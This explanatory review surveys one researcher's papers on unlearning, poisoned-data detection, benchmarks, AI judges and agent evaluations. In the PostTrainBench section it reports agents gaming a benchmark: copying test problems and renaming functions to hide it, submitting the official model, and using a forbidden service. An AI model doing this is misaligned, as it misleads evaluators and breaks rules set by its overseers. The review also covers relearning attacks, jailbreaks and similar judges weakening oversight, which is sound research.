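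Their method, REM, adds spare neurons to the trained network. It first makes the original part forget the known bad images, then trains on all the data again while steering the corruption into the spare neurons, and finally deletes those neurons. They tested it with 1,000 corrupted images, of which the developer knew between 10% and 100%. Averaged over those shares and three kinds of corruption, the repaired network correctly labelled 81% of the corrupted images, compared with 54% after retraining and 35% for the untouched network. REM and retraining both kept about 90% accuracy on clean images. This is substantial progress towards the general method that was missing in 2024, though only for small image classifiers.

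### Tracing bad data from one mistake

*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a case where a developer has noticed a strange mistake by the finished model but hasn't found any corrupted training data. Prabhu is one of the paper's six authors.

The method builds on influence functions, which estimate how much each training image contributed to a particular prediction. Used directly, they often pick the wrong images. Delta-Influence instead alters the misclassified image in several ways, giving it a random label and also blurring, rotating or recolouring it. For training image *i* and alteration *j*, it computes

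change(*i*, *j*) = influence of *i* on the altered image − influence of *i* on the original.

The alterations break the link between the attacker's pattern and the wrong label, so the influence of poisoned images drops sharply. The influence of clean images usually changes only slightly or inconsistently. The method flags a training image if its influence drops past a threshold under nearly all the alterations, and the developer then retrains without the flagged images.

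This cut the attack's success rate below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset, while the next best detectors did so in three. But most of the images it flagged were clean. For one attack on CIFAR10, it caught all 500 poisoned images but also flagged about 3,260 clean ones, a precision of 13.3%. Retraining and continued training worked well despite such errors, while Scrub and SSD lost accuracy. REM was tested on lists without false alarms, so it may not work well with lists like these.

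Against Witches' Brew, an attack that subtly alters images without changing their labels, Delta-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images (19.4%). Removing the images it had flagged ended the attack, whereas removing the other 403 poisoned images left it fully effective. Finding a small share can therefore be enough if it includes the images that make the attack work, which a random sample may miss. However, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on a validation set to balance detection against false alarms, and a real defender who knows of only one mistake might not be able to do that.

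### Unlearning for AI safety

Goel worked on corrective unlearning with a grant through the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, which supports research on AI safety. Prabhu's next paper on unlearning, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025), reviews what unlearning could contribute to that field and reports no new experiments. Prabhu is third of its 19 authors.

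Barez and colleagues consider using unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone make weapons or break into computers. Unlearning might also make models harder to jailbreak, which means getting around their safeguards with carefully written prompts. It might correct unwanted behavior learned in training, such as giving long answers because human raters prefer them. A more speculative use is to remove what a model knows about its own situation, so that it can't exploit the weaknesses of the people who check it. They consider legal compliance and privacy the most promising use because the data to remove is identifiable.

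Dangerous knowledge is harder to deal with because much of it is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm depending on who uses it. A model that knows how software vulnerabilities work can help an attacker, but a programmer needs the same knowledge to write secure code. Removing this knowledge could also weaken the model's safeguards, since a model may have to understand a threat to recognise it.

A capable model might also infer deleted facts from the ones that remain. If two harmless facts together imply a dangerous third, deleting the third achieves little if the model can infer it from the other two. The developer would also have to delete one of the harmless facts or damage the model's reasoning.

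Repeated deletion compounds the damage to a model, because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have damaged. At a loss of 1% per round, the total loss after ten rounds would be almost 10%. Barez and colleagues also warn that safety measures can interfere with each other. Their further warning, that models might become resistant to change after many cycles of unlearning and retraining, is a conjecture.

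They conclude that unlearning is one part of a broader approach to safety. It suits removing specific data, but developers should look for other ways to control what a model can do.

It is unclear how much Prabhu contributed to this conclusion. According to the contribution statement, Barez conceived and led the project and wrote most of the manuscript, while Fu and Prabhu contributed substantially to the sections on applications and on existing methods and tests, and edited the paper extensively. The statement does not specifically credit Prabhu with the section on open problems, which contains most of the argument about limits. The other unlearning papers are also joint work, so none of them is a statement of Prabhu's personal view on safety.

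### Whether the knowledge is really gone

Some sceptics think proponents of unlearning promise something they can't define. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing what the model produces, neither of which guarantees the other. They point to an image generator that can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because it learned from people's holiday photographs, even though its developers used no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him.

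The same problem arises with dangerous knowledge. High-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but few people would want a model that knows no chemistry. A user can also put the missing information into the prompt and ask the model to reason about it.

Developers may not need to remove all of a model's knowledge of biology, because the dangerous part may be narrow enough to delete without much harm to the rest. This is plausible for isolated facts but less so for skills, which draw on knowledge from many places. Corrective unlearning largely avoids the problem of definition, because it succeeds when the model gives the right answer on the affected inputs.

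Other sceptics say that current methods hide knowledge without removing it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that had to forget the language a fictional author writes in. The standard scores fell, one from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model's answers still contained "English". Further training can also bring back knowledge that seemed lost. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), even a little training on unrelated material can do this, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the same weakness. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings.

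Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that if a tester trains the model on the topic it was supposed to forget, the model may relearn the answers from the test. They also found that results vary greatly from task to task, so current tests can make unlearning look better or worse than it is. Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal co-wrote both this paper and the *Open Problems* review, so the two sides of the dispute share some authors.

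The objection applies to the experiments in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, where the attacker trained the model on material about the forgotten subject. It can't easily explain recovery after training on unrelated material, which doesn't contain the answers, so such recovery is better evidence that the knowledge remained in the model after unlearning.

Newer methods resist relearning better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a small language model that had unlearned hazardous biology. After relearning from 60 examples, the model answered 63% of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly with a standard method and 36% with the new protection. Guessing would score about 25%. This was a mild attack, and a determined attacker could use more examples.

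How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. When the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, so unlearning that is easy to reverse offers little protection. If a company keeps the weights private and controls further training, even imperfect suppression may help, provided users can't recover the knowledge through prompts. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods still trade completeness and robustness against practicality.

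## How to measure what AI models can do

Much of the dispute over unlearning is about whether the tests are any good. Prabhu and colleagues in the Tübingen group have the same doubt about tests of AI models in general. They argue that common tests misstate what models can do, and that better ones should show where a model fails and whether it improves with experience.

### Common and rare concepts

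A "zero-shot" test measures how well a model recognises categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. The image-and-text model CLIP became famous for doing this well. But CLIP models learn from huge collections of captioned web pictures, so they may have already seen most of the test categories.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues took 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth", from 27 tests. For each concept, they counted how many pictures in five training datasets showed it and had a caption naming it. They then compared these counts with the scores of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP and the rest image generators. Udandarao and Prabhu contributed equally.

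Scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*n*),

where *n* is the number of training pictures of a concept, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the test. Every tenfold increase in *n* adds the same amount, *b*. If *a* and *b* were both 10 points, for example, accuracy would rise like this:

| Training pictures of the concept | Accuracy | Extra pictures for the last 10 points |
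|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | – |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |

Over two-thirds of the concepts hardly ever occurred in the training data. The team built a new test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition.

Models might do well on common concepts only because their training data contain pictures very similar to the test pictures. To check this, the team looked at a model trained on a set of 200 million pictures after the 50 million most similar to the test pictures had been removed. Its accuracy fell considerably, but the straight line remained. The same pattern appeared in models trained only on computer-generated pictures.

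The main weakness is that the line compares different concepts within finished models, and the study did not test the effect of adding more pictures of a single concept. A wormsnake may be hard to recognise partly because it looks like other small snakes, in which case more pictures of wormsnakes would help less than the line suggests. Larger models also lost less accuracy on the rare concepts, so the number of pictures needed for a given gain is not fixed. The study gives good evidence that "zero-shot" is a misleading name for what CLIP does, but weaker evidence that only exponentially more data can improve it.

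### Gains that disappear on repetition

In early 2025, many research groups reported improving the mathematical reasoning of small language models. They often tested the models on AIME, an American high-school competition with 30 questions a year. One extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points, and the same model can score quite differently on two attempts because its word choices are partly random.

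In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. AIME scores varied by up to 15 points. Moving a model to a different computer cluster shifted its score by up to 8 points, even when the team averaged several runs. Prabhu and Bethge supervised the study, which extends the complaint behind GDumb and RanDumb to language models.

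The team then retested published models under the same conditions, with ten runs each on AIME. Some had been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Others had been trained with supervised fine-tuning, here by copying worked solutions from a stronger model. The figures after ± show the spread between single runs.

| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
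|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting model for the next three | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7% ± 5.5 | 24.0% ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Starting model for OpenThinker | 12.3% ± 3.2 | 7.3% ± 3.4 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5% ± 6.2 | 26.0% ± 4.4 |

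The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15%, and these vanished. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both exams.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in STILL-3 over its starting model, which looks too harsh for the 2024 exam. Averaging ten runs divides the uncertainty by √10, reducing it from 4.8 points to 1.5 for the starting model and from 5.5 to 1.7 for STILL-3. The uncertainty in the difference between them is √(1.5² + 1.7²), or about 2.3 points, and STILL-3 leads by 6.0. On the 2025 exam, however, it leads by only 1.7 points. Repeating the same 30 questions can show that a gain on them is real, but new questions are needed to test whether it extends to others.

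The paper's case for supervised fine-tuning over reinforcement learning is less secure, because the two groups of models started from different points. OpenThinker was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. R1-Distill had already been trained on solutions from the same teacher before reinforcement learning was applied, so it probably had less left to gain. Reinforcement learning often helped a lot when it started from models without such a teacher. One of the resulting models, Open Reasoner Zero, clearly beat the official version of its base model. These were also small open models, so the results are limited evidence about reinforcement learning at the scale the largest companies can afford.

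### AI models as judges

Developers increasingly use one AI model to grade another because people are slow and expensive graders. They usually avoid letting a model grade itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether that precaution is enough, since a judge might also favour models that resemble it. Goel conceived the project, and Prabhu helped with several parts and co-wrote the paper.

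Their similarity measure, CAPA, counts how often two models give the same answer and corrects for how often they would do so by chance. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. For multiple-choice questions with *k* options,

chance = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1),

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance)/(1 − chance),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than two independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

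Suppose two models always commit to a single answer and each gets 70% of four-option questions right. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 52%. Suppose also that both are right on 60% of the questions and both are wrong on 20%. If they give the same wrong answer on 16% of the questions, they agree on 76%, and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.5. If their wrong answers always differ, they agree on only 60%, and CAPA falls to 0.17. An older measure, error consistency, would be 0.52 in both cases because it counts any question both models get wrong as agreement.

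CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to each answer option. If one model splits its probability 49–51 between two options and another splits it 51–49, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products, which here gives an agreement of about 0.5 instead of 0.

In the judging experiment, nine models graded 39 other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. More accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge more, but the link remained after the team controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions,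 the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Similarity matters for training too. In a second experiment, weaker teacher models labelled the training data for stronger student models. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the teachers' 79.2%. The students gained more on tasks where they and their teachers made different mistakes, which suggests that they learned things they didn't already know.

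Goel and colleagues then compared 130 language models with others of similar ability from different developers. Stronger models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, model judges will increasingly miss errors that they would make themselves, while people come to depend on them more.

These are correlations, as the paper acknowledges. Proving that similarity causes the bias would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Errors in a benchmark's answer key could explain part of the trend among stronger models, though probably not all of it. Where the key is wrong, good models that agree on the true answer appear to share a mistake.

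Some of Prabhu's other papers partly address these problems. In Answer Matching (2025), the judge receives the correct answer and only has to decide whether a free-text response means the same thing. ONEBench pools individual questions from many benchmarks so that users can assemble a test of the skill they care about. REFUTE asks a model for an input on which an incorrect program fails, to test whether the model can find errors.

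### Agents that train other models

PostTrainBench, from Rank and colleagues, tests whether an AI agent can do part of an AI researcher's job. Prabhu is third of its seven authors. The agent receives a base model, which has had only pretraining, and must train it to score higher on a given benchmark. The agent has ten hours on one powerful graphics chip, internet access and a script for measuring progress, but no training data or starter code. It may not train the model on the test questions, alter the scoring or substitute another model. Another AI model checks for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

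Rank and colleagues describe one run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Google model to write Python. The Google model initially scored 0%. Claude found about 203,000 training examples and wrote a filter to remove test questions, but its first attempt ran out of time after nearly six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the Google model scored 28.7%. A last attempt with 30,000 examples brought the score to 37.3%. Claude's own computation cost $4.62.

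The four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. The table shows averages over the four models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the March 2026 paper. The official models are the versions that the base models' developers released for general use.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with solved examples in the prompt | After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
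| Using software functions | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Python programming | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

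The agent tripled the base score, which overstates its achievement because base models often know an answer but present it in the wrong format. That is why they score below random guessing on the science questions. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt raises the average to 18.1% without any training. The agent's remaining lead of 5.1 points comes entirely from the benchmark on using software functions, where examples barely helped. On the other six benchmarks together, the agent did slightly worse than base models given examples.

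Agents occasionally beat the official models. One agent raised a Google model's score on a test of using functions to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent only had to do well on that one test, while Google needed a model that could do many things. In issue 449 of the AI research newsletter *ImportAI*, Jack Clark answers "yes, but not as well as humans" to whether agents can do this work, which is a fair summary.

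Some agents cheated. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the official one instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, then did so more than four hours later. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of its working memory by then.

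They also warn that more capable agents break more rules, citing Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had none, so capability alone can't explain the violations.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled that about six months later. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) used the same 28 combinations to compare newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have improved results by giving agents more structure. For example, AutoTrainess divides the work into explicit steps such as planning, data preparation and evaluation, and DataMaster keeps a tree of alternative datasets and a record of what worked. Agents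 can therefore now do more than the March scores indicate.

### Forecasting the news

In most benchmarks, a model answers each question once and has no chance to learn from the result. In FutureSim, which Goel and colleagues released in May 2026, an agent makes forecasts while past news is replayed over 88 simulated days. It starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 questions about events up to 28 March 2026, all of which happened after its training data ends. Each day, new articles become available and the agent learns the answers to any questions that have fallen due. It decides what to search for and which forecasts to revise before moving on to the next day.

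The agents search a fixed archive of 7.36 million dated articles from 141 news sources, and the software hides any article published after the simulated date. Ordinary web search would reveal later events because its date filters are unreliable.

The questions have no list of options. An agent names up to five possible outcomes and gives each a probability, and the total may be less than 1. The score is

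1 − Σ (*p* − *r*)²,

where *p* is the probability of an outcome and *r* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The sum also includes the true outcome if the agent failed to list it, with *p* = 0. A perfect forecast scores 1, no forecast scores 0 and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores −1.

On the project's website, Goel and colleagues give a forecast by GPT 5.5 of who would become Nepal's prime minister:

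| Candidate | Probability | Squared error if Balendra Shah wins | Squared error if nobody listed wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balendra Shah | 0.34 | 0.4356 | 0.1156 |
| Khagendra Sunar | 0.18 | 0.0324 | 0.0324 |
| Sushila Karki | 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Kulman Ghising | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| Gagan Thapa | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Somebody else | 0 | – | 1.0000 |
| Sum of errors | | 0.4913 | 1.1713 |
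| **Score** | | **0.51** | **−0.17** |

The formula rewards honest probabilities. Suppose an agent names only Shah, with probability *p*, when Shah's true chance of winning is *q*. The agent scores 2*p* − *p*² if Shah wins and −*p*² otherwise, so its expected score is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = *q*. If the true chance is 0.34, a forecast of 0.34 scores 0.12 on average, while a forecast of 1 scores −0.32.

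GPT 5.5 did best, and by the end its top answer was right on about 25% of the questions. The models with public weights scored below zero with their usual software, which is worse than making no forecasts. Even GPT 5.5 was overconfident. In 27% of its wrong final forecasts, it gave its top answer a probability of at least 0.5.

The main difficulty in interpreting FutureSim is that fresh news makes the questions easier over the 88 days, so a rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that an agent has learned from experience. When the team ran GPT 5.5 without new articles, it ended at 17.9% instead of 24.8%, so news explains much of its performance. When they asked it each question separately, one day before the answer was due, it reached 31.2%. The agent in the simulation could have found the same articles, but it was carrying over earlier forecasts and had to work on hundreds of questions at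 once.

The clearest evidence of poor learning comes from a test in which every agent started with the weak opening forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus. The agents learned from the resolved questions that these forecasts were scoring below zero. Most improved, but none got back to zero, which some had done easily with their own forecasts. Memory did help, since all three models in another experiment did worse when they couldn't keep notes.

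All the questions came from one outlet, Al Jazeera, and covered one winter, so the ranking might change with other news. GPT 5.5 anticipated the betting market Polymarket on the Super Bowl but did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards. Newer models have appeared since May, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which *TrainExplorer* tested, so the 25% result dates from spring 2026 and doesn't show the current limit.
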